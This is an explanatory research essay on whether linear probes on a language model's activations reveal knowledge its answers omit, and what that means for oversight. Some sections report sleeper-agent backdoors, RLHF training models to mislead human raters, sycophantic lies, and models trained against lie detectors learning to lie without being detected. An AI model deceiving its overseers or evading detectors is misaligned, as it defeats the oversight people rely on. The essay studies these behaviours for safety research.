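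Another of their experiments produced a failure that fits none of the three diagnoses. They tested five models with three wordings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). The other 30 used arbitrary letters as labels, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards.

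No threshold can repair a reversed ranking, but flipping the sign would turn 0.03 into 0.97. A fair output-based baseline should therefore fit both a slope and an offset,

p = sigmoid(a · m + b),

where a may be negative. This is a probe with a single input, the answer margin, and anyone with access to the output scores can fit it.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

In the experiments so far, the model judged answers that someone else supplied. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, then trained classifiers to predict which ones were correct. One kind of classifier used the models' hidden states, and the other used ten visible features of the text, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

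The visible features did at least as well as the probe. When conclusions were labelled by keyword overlap with the right answer, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new argument patterns and the probe had 0.856. Two language-model judges also relabelled the conclusions, and under their strict standard the visible features scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe scored 0.818. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, which a classifier could detect without any information about the logic.

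The keyword labels also marked far too many conclusions as correct, 15.7% compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. Because keyword overlap depends partly on how the text looks, a probe can predict these labels from the text's appearance. The result shows that a probe's success on freely written answers isn't evidence that the hidden states contain knowledge of the logic unless the probe beats a baseline of this kind. The hidden states may still have contained that knowledge.

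### Ranking the answers to a single question

Gekhman and colleagues avoid thresholds altogether by defining knowledge as a ranking. For a question q, they collect correct answers a and plausible incorrect answers ã, and use information from the model to give each one a score S. Their measure is also called K, but it isn't the accuracy K used above, so call it K_rank:

K_rank(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of all pairs),

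where each pair combines one correct answer with one incorrect answer. They average this over questions. It resembles an AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, and a tie counts as a failure.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored six candidate answers using Gemma 2 9B:

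| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K_rank** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the label for "correct" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is correct. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But the probe gives every candidate less than 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier with the usual threshold it would reject both correct answers.

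The full study had about 1,700 questions on four subjects: people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. The researchers chose these because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the most likely answer and 1,000 random samples from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a separate language model marked them. They added the dataset's correct answer when it was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of questions.

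The probe had a higher average K_rank than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and subject. On average, it scored 40% higher than P(True), which was always the best output score. (A gap of 40% would be, for example, 0.70 against 0.50.) The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

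The gap looks much smaller when measured as accuracy. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the sample with the highest generation probability raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers also put the correct answer among the candidates, the probe's top-scoring answer was right 32.0% of the time. The gap between probe and output is therefore 2.5 points, or 10.8 if someone who already knows the answer adds it to the candidates. This problem doesn't arise on a multiple-choice test, because the correct option is always listed.

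### Why a misplaced threshold can't explain the ranking gap

Suppose that P(True) suffers from the same fault as the 0.6B model's answers, so that the model is far too ready to call any proposed answer correct. Every candidate's score then includes the same unwanted constant c. But

S(q, a) + c > S(q, ã) + c exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, ã),

so the constant doesn't affect K_rank, even if it differs from question to question. Nor does any other change that preserves the order of the scores. The threshold correction that recovered 31 points in the logic experiment would recover nothing here. At most, a large offset could push several scores so close to 1 that rounding turns them into ties, as may have happened with the two scores of 0.980 in the Volvo example.

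Other unwanted terms differ between answers to the same question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) points out that the probability of a long answer depends on its length and on how many ways there are to phrase it. A correct answer may have a low probability because the model divides its probability among several wordings. Adjusting for length removes part of this bias. P(True) avoids most of it because the model chooses between the same two labels whatever the proposed answer. This may be why P(True) was the best output score.

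The smaller component of the logic gap is more likely to explain the ranking gap. The fixed direction u that determines the margin may not be the best one for separating right from wrong. Villuri and colleagues found that the separation along u was 75% of the separation along the probe's direction in the 0.6B model and equal to it in the 4B model. If the models in the *Inside-Out* study use a poor direction for obscure facts, a probe could rank the answers better than any of their output scores.

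### The probe had labels and the output scores had none

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 4,000 labelled examples, one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 2,000 questions. The output scores used no labelled examples, not even in the prompt for P(True). Some of the 40% gap may therefore come from the probe's training on labels rather than from a difference between activations and outputs.

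The researchers tried to keep the probe from learning new facts. They removed training questions that overlapped with the test and kept only those that the model already answered correctly, so that the labels would mostly reflect information the model had. Halving the training set made little difference. But the probe still learned from the labels what distinguishes right from wrong answers on these four subjects. The correct training answers also matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect ones came from very random sampling. If the two differed in style, the probe could have learned to prefer answers that look like the dataset's, including those that the researchers added to the test. A text-only baseline would help rule this out.

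Earlier experiments suggest that labels can make a large difference. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct questions to GPT2-XL, an early language model. They noted that the probe learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any, so they also fine-tuned the model on correct answers:

| Dataset | Original model's answers (%) | Probe on original model (%) | Probe's lead over original model (points) | Probe's lead over fine-tuned model (points) |
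|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 | −6.9 |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 | −4.0 |

The probe's lead over the model was largest on CREAK, but it fell behind there once the model had labels too. Liu and colleagues also found that in many disagreements, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. They found only a few cases where the probe was confidently right and the model was confidently wrong.

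Kapoor and colleagues trained a probe and a form of P(True) on the same roughly 20,000 graded answers. The probe was a small neural network on frozen activations. For P(True), they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to output the right verdict on each answer. These verdicts predicted correctness better than the probe did, especially for open-ended answers. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which have no access to the model's internal state, did about as well as the probe, so much of what the probe used was available from the text of the question and answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also trains probes on other models that read the same question, to separate such public information from signals private to one model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

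Fine-tuning changes the weights, so neither comparison shows how much information the original models' output scores contained. For *Inside-Out*, the most direct test would be to train a logistic regression on its three output scores, using the same 4,000 examples as the probe, and compute K_rank again. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the outputs.

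### Facts that come out in another context

All the output scores in that study also depend on how the researchers asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' written answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply the missing name or date after reading the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

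The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that a model would otherwise almost never give.

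Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations. If so, a thousand failed samples show only that one prompt doesn't work, and another output-based method might still elicit the answer. They used different facts and models from *Inside-Out*, so we can't infer from their results how much of its 40% gap a better prompt would close.

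### Knowledge and prediction in multiple-choice questions

Park and colleagues trained a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and, on the same activations, a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the activations contained both the model's upcoming choice and, on some benchmarks, a better one. In later layers, the two probes used almost perpendicular sets of directions.

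Models often favour a particular option position or letter. This simplest kind of miscalibration is unlikely to explain the largest gaps that Park and colleagues found, because they took steps to limit it. They tried 32 prompt formats for each benchmark and kept the one with the most balanced choices. They also presented each question with its options in several orders.

A model's preference about the content of the options could explain part of the gap. On the questions about age and religion from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the correct option is "undetermined" about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it for 13% to 27% of questions, while the knowledge probes chose it for 38% to 51%. Adding a constant to the score of whichever option says "undetermined" might close part of this gap without using the activations. Park and colleagues compared their remedy with two other methods that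 use a model's internal layers, but not with this correction.

Their remedy, KAPPA, changes the activation vector h so that the prediction probe's scores become equal to the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred),

where the columns of W are the prediction probe's directions and s_know and s_pred are the two probes' scores for the options. This is the smallest change to h that has the desired effect. In practice they amplified the knowledge scores. Applied to six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, not far below the knowledge probe's 76.3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it closed only a quarter of the 21.3-point gap.

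These gains show that the models can use the knowledge probe's scores when someone inserts them. They don't show that the models already had the information in those scores, because the scores include anything the probe learned from its labels. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without seeing any options, the intervention raised its accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 41.7% to 44.2%.

The gap on TruthfulQA also persists in larger models. It was 22.2 points for Qwen3 4B, 14.2 for the 14B version and 9.6 for the 32B version. The logic gap nearly disappears at 4B, but the same evidently isn't true for questions with tempting wrong answers.

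On school mathematics, in contrast, the probe was sometimes a very poor ceiling. Qwen3 14B chose the right option on 63.5% of GSM8k questions, while its probe did so on only 56.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 91.6% when it answered without options, presumably because it could work through the steps in writing. The gap of 2.5 points for this model greatly understated how much its accuracy could improve.

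### Charging oversight for a fault that recalibration would repair

Let A_fit be the accuracy of a simple rule, such as a threshold, fitted to the model's output scores with the same labels as the probe. The probe-output gap then splits into two parts:

G = (A_fit − A_output) + (A_probe − A_fit).

Only the second part requires access to the activations. For the 0.6B model the parts are 31.0 and 8.8 points.

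The difference can reverse a verdict on an oversight scheme. Imagine that a supervisor with 70% accuracy had trained a student with the same scores as the 0.6B model. The student's own answers would give

PGR_probe = (50.0 − 70) / (89.8 − 70) = −1.01,

which looks like a disaster. With the threshold in the right place, the same student would score (81.0 − 70) / (89.8 − 70) = 0.56. The raw gap charges the scheme with failing to elicit 39.8 points of knowledge, although 31.0 of them are already in the student's output scores.

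The offset may predate the oversight. Villuri and colleagues tested a version of the 0.6B model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and its margins were already 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Measuring the offset before and after oversight would show whether the scheme caused it, worsened it or left it unchanged.

Recalibration doesn't help someone who receives only the student's YES or NO, which is still useless. It also requires some information about the truth. Using the median as the threshold worked because exactly half the conclusions were valid. If only 20% had been valid, the median would still have accepted half of them, and even a perfect ranking would have been no more than 70% accurate. The threshold also has to suit the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues reused one wording's threshold for another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two offsets were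 similar, but 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations.

Recalibration can also leave a large gap. Burns, Ye and colleagues found a 16.5-point gap even after balancing the models' answers between the two options. This balancing doesn't give the output scores everything that the probe gained from labels, but it rules out a simple excess of one answer as the cause of the gap.

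## Should the probe read the model before or after oversight training?

A probe's accuracy can depend on whether researchers fit it before or after oversight training, as shown by the rise from 72% to 78% in the GPT-4 experiment. A probe fitted before training estimates how much knowledge was available for the scheme to elicit, while one fitted afterward estimates how much the trained model still has, including knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers.

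### Two gaps for one student

Let A_before and A_after be the accuracies of probes trained on correct labels before and after the oversight, both tested on the questions that the student answers. Each gives a gap:

G_before = A_before − A_student

G_after = A_after − A_student

It follows that

G_before = G_after + (A_before − A_after).

Suppose the student is right 70% of the time and the probe's accuracy falls from 85% to 73% during training. G_after is only 3 points, so the student's answers seem to reflect nearly all of its knowledge. G_before is 15 points because it also includes the 12 points of lost probe accuracy.

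In the table below, a high reading is well above the student's accuracy and a low one is about equal to it.

| Before training | After training | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information survived, and the student doesn't use it in its answers. |
| High | Low | Training eroded the information or put it in a form that a linear probe can't read. |
| Low | High | Training made the right answers easier to read, or taught the model something new, without getting it to state them. |
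| Low | Low | Either the student states what it knows, or a linear probe can't find the rest. |

G_after is seriously flawed for comparing oversight schemes because a scheme can shrink it by destroying information. A_before gives the same ceiling to every scheme that starts from the same model, and it can be measured before training. Probing a model before fine-tuning can also predict where the fine-tuning will generalise. Mehri and Schütze reproduced this result after shuffling their arbitrary labels and after taking the labels from 13 other categories of word. But testing whether a trained model is concealing information requires A_after, because training may have removed the information that A_before measured.

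### Good features under a biased output layer

The idea that training can spoil a model's answers without spoiling its representations comes partly from work on images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The labels were all correct, but the backgrounds were misleading because most or all waterbirds appeared over water and most or all landbirds over land. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test images where it was least accurate.

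| Training images whose background matched the bird | Accuracy on natural backgrounds (%) | Accuracy on plain grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row had never seen a waterbird on land, and it usually failed on the hardest combination. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced images. It had learned about both birds and backgrounds, but its output layer gave the background too much weight. To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only that layer on a small balanced set of images, which amounts to fitting a linear probe and using its predictions as the network's output.

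These networks started from weights already trained on other photographs, so they may have learned about birds before the biased training. A second experiment used networks trained from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the mismatched combination they handled worst. A logistic regression on their final features could still identify the bottom half accurately when it showed clothing or other digits. For cars and trucks, which are harder, it succeeded only if the digit had sometimes disagreed with the label in training.

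This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that a flawed supervisor's labels are sometimes wrong. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) studies networks that have memorised corrupted labels. A linear probe on their activations generalises better than the networks' own outputs, and writing the probe into the last layer's weights transfers that advantage to the networks.

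### Truth probes before and after post-training

Developers use post-training to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then train on preferences or rewards. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B by fitting difference-in-means probes on five sets of true and false statements and testing them on a sixth.

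| Test statements | Base model (%) | Post-trained model (%) | Base model's probe on post-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animal | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Assorted facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Average probe accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.7% after post-training, and the base model's probe did as well on the post-trained model as the new probe did. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model lost information. In the inventors row, the new probe was 4 points less accurate than the old one had been, but the old probe recovered most of that loss on the new activations, so the information was still there and the new probe had found a worse direction. Du and colleagues' formula for the probe has no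 adjustable offset, so some of the changes may also come from activations moving past a fixed threshold.

Du and colleagues also looked for where the model stores facts. They replaced activations from a false statement with those from a true one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded which replacements moved the answer towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and post-trained models had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. However, the test statements were simple and uncontroversial, and ordinary post-training doesn't reward a model for getting them wrong.

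Post-training can change a model's answers substantially while probe accuracy stays the same. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The AUROC of the models' own output scores, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, rose after post-training from 0.71 to 0.99 for OLMo 2 and from 0.27 to 1.00 for Apertus. G_before would have correctly predicted room for improvement in both models.

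For a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made the output scores less informative in 14 of 18 comparisons. Probes could still read authorship throughout. At the tokens of the text itself, a probe fitted to one version of a model worked almost as well on the other, though many of these probes were too close to perfect for the test to reveal much. At the token where the answer forms, newly fitted probes did worse after post-training on at least one type of text in four of the six model families. An experimenter who reads only the answer token may therefore conclude that a model has lost information that is still readable at other tokens.

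A probe's accuracy before and after post-training also depends on the examples used to train the probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) after post-training. Probes trained on examples of sycophancy scored above 0.95 on the post-trained 70B model, so post-training had moved the signal away from the direction that marks ordinary falsehoods rather than eroding it.

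A probe's score can also rise for reasons other than what the model knows. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on wrong answers raised the AUROC of honesty probes by 0.162 to 0.275, from baselines of 0.725 to 0.838. As the paper acknowledges, the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning. Changing the prompt can also alter a probe's results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), asking the model to judge correctness made the probe's direction for factual statements almost perpendicular to the one found without that request. A comparison that gives the base model plain text and the trained model a chat prompt therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with that of training.

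### Good and bad labels, same probe reading

Laubrock also ran an experiment close to oversight training. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some conditions, he added about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. The stereotyped labels were correct half of the time. The table gives approximate AUROCs for the models' output scores, converted from his sensitivity scores.

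| Labels on the added judgements | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added judgements | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Correct | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Stereotyped | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

On the chat messages, a probe had an AUROC of about 0.84 before training and between 0.82 and 0.85 after it, whichever of these labels the model had learned from. Probing the trained model therefore reveals almost nothing about how good the supervision was. The model's output scores reveal more, but they are not a simple measure of supervision quality. Training on correct labels for news articles made the model worse than chance on chats, where the cues that distinguish AI from human writing are reversed. A probe fitted on the news articles before any of this fine-tuning made the same error, and its scores on individual chats had a correlation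 of 0.68 with the output scores of the correctly supervised model.

High probe accuracy in this task is weak evidence of latent knowledge, because classifiers that counted words separated human from AI texts about as well as the probes did. The experiment does show that a small set of labels can redirect a model's answers with little effect on what a probe can read.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

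In the most worrying version of this effect, a model would learn from its supervisors to defend answers it could have recognised as wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might cause this, because it typically trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the association between what a model had been told about a fact and what it then claimed, on a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. RLHF reduced it from 0.575 to 0.269, while the model's beliefs, judged by multiple-choice questions, changed much less. The paper didn't use a probe, but we would expect this pattern if the model kept the information and stopped using it in its answers.

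In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge, under time limits, outputs from models before and after RLHF. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, though correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for one version of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

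Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors from activations. They started from a method that had detected flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3% in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write such code when given a trigger. The original detector used the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues replaced this detector with a one-layer neural network and tuned its settings, but the network did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model.

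This experiment tested whether a detector that works on planted flaws also works on errors that arise from RLHF. The paper's main text reports no reading from before RLHF and doesn't specify which labelled examples the network learned from. The detector's failure is therefore not evidence of a low probe ceiling, and it can't show whether RLHF eroded the model's knowledge, RLHF concealed it, or the model had none to begin with.

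Later work casts doubt on the rest of the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no story text. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran, a newer model with full stories and written reasoning improved from 49% to 72% accuracy during RLHF. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people.

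Their criticism matters for when to probe, because a model that can't see the relevant passage can't know the answer, except by luck or from clues in the question. Probe readings on its persuasive errors would therefore be low both before and after training. The approval figures alone can't distinguish such a model from one that knew the answer and argued against it.

### A probe that takes part in training

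A probe whose score influences training is no longer an independent measure of the result. Suppose an overseer trains the student on a probe's labels and the student copies them perfectly. If the probe is right 80% of the time, the student is too, so the gap between their accuracies is zero even if better training could have reached 90%.

Using a probe indirectly has similar effects. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) fitted a linear lie detector to Llama 3.1 8B and used it only when labelling pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. An undetected lie scored highest, at 2, compared with 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a detected lie.

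With one reinforcement-learning method, training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its responses, while training with one that caught 57% produced a model that lied in 93%. Nearly all of the second model's responses scored below the threshold for a lie. A method that learned from fixed pairs of responses, without generating new ones during training, kept the lying rate under 25% at realistic detection rates.

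Cundy and Gleave scored the responses by running them through the original model, not the newly trained one. The trained model had learned wordings that the old detector misjudged, so keeping an untouched copy of the model and its probe doesn't make the probe independent of the training. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful responses, and a stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

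*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, FAR.AI, found that larger models did better. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. Lie detectors may therefore be useful in training, but measuring the outcome with the same detector would miss all of that 14%. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring that plays no part in the labelling. For the probe-output gap, this means fitting a fresh probe to correct labels that were not used to train the student or the detector.

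## Can a probe set the ceiling on questions that nobody can label?

Every probe ceiling so far has needed correct labels. Oversight matters most on questions that nobody can label, because an overseer with correct labels could train the model on them directly. A probe for those questions would have to learn from easier questions that people can label, or find the truth in the activations without labels.

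Even a perfect substitute wouldn't reveal the probe-output gap G, because nobody can compute an accuracy without the right answers. An overseer can only count how often the probe and the model disagree. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time they do. If they disagree on a share d of the questions, and the probe is right in a share r of those disagreements, then

G = d × r − d × (1 − r) = d (2r − 1).

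If d is 20%, G is 16 points when r is 0.9, zero when r is 0.5 and −8 points when r is 0.3. The overseer can observe d but has to infer r from experiments on other questions whose answers are known.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known probe that needs no labels is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, from the same paper in which Burns, Ye and colleagues used a labelled probe as a ceiling. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right. The procedure has three steps:

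1. Record the model's activations for a contrast pair for each question, and subtract the average for each answer word.
2. Apply a linear probe to each activation. This gives two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true.
3. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. After training, the probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

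Minimising the loss separates the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, which uses a small amount of label information. They also outlined a way to choose without labels. The table compares CCS with the models' own balanced answers and with the labelled probe. Each figure is an average over ten datasets.

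| Model | Own answers (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) | Gap with CCS (points) | Gap with labelled probe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 | 15.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 5.7 | 22.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 12.7 | 25.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| **Average** | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 4.0 | 16.5 |

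Using CCS instead of the labelled probe as the ceiling shrinks the average gap by more than three quarters. A constant correction would not fix this, because CCS captures about half of the gap measured with the labelled probe in T5 and none of it in RoBERTa. Some of that gap may also come from what the labelled probe learned from its labels, so the true gap could lie between the two estimates.

CCS had a larger advantage over UnifiedQA's own answers when the prompt was misleading. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, and UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate mistakes. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other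 models.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that nothing in the loss is specific to knowledge. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question begins with "What". Now imagine a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers reproduce h exactly. A second theorem starts from any existing probe and constructs another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way one likes. (It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

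These theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to about 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, detected which word was present with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also found the added word instead of the sentiment.

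CCS can do this even though both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word. The probe can't read that word alone, because it must give opposite outputs for the two texts to get a low loss. In an online discussion of the paper, below a post by Farquhar and colleagues, participants worked out that the probe reads a combination of the answer word and the added word. This combination is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed" and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier can't compute it from two separate features, but the model's activations seem to contain it as its own feature. Subtracting the averages removes the answer word but leaves the combination.

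Opinions are a more troubling distraction. When the prompt included a remark that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the question itself, but when it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. PCA and k-means were less affected. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the first test the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

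A logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers were still readable. An added word or opinion could therefore lower a ceiling estimated with CCS to chance without removing any information from the model.

Predicting Alice's opinion is similar to what the human simulator does in the diamond vault. A person's probabilities for "it is there" and "it is not there" add up to 1 whatever they believe about the diamond, so consistency can't distinguish the person's belief from the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. In the post, they give a chance of over 95% that CCS won't directly help implement alignment strategies, and a 70% chance that the same is true of all unsupervised methods based on consistency. Not all of their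 tests supported this view. When they tried to show that CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, they got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

### Two ceilings and three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods and compared them with two explicit ceilings. One ceiling was a linear probe, a classifier outside the model, trained on correct labels for the task. The other was the model's own output scores when its prompt included correctly labelled examples. Neither changes the model's weights.

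They compared these ceilings with CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting, none of which used correct labels. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on simple labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to the real task. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which judged each claim without writing out any reasoning.

Their first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. The 8B model was given two solutions to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K and had to identify the correct one. Adding a sentence to the prompt about a professor favouring one answer, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense changed them by less than 2.

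The effect was stronger on real text. One dataset labels political statements by whether they are factually correct and whether they are left-wing, and the two labels are uncorrelated. The prompt asked about factual correctness, but the predictions of every method without correct labels, except ensembles of PCA directions, matched political leaning better. A probe that follows a feature uncorrelated with the truth is about 50% accurate, so using it as the ceiling would make the gap close to zero or negative whatever the model knew. When the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

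The second challenge was unbalanced training data. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Subtracting the average for each answer word should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. CCS and PCA got much worse when all the mathematical solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

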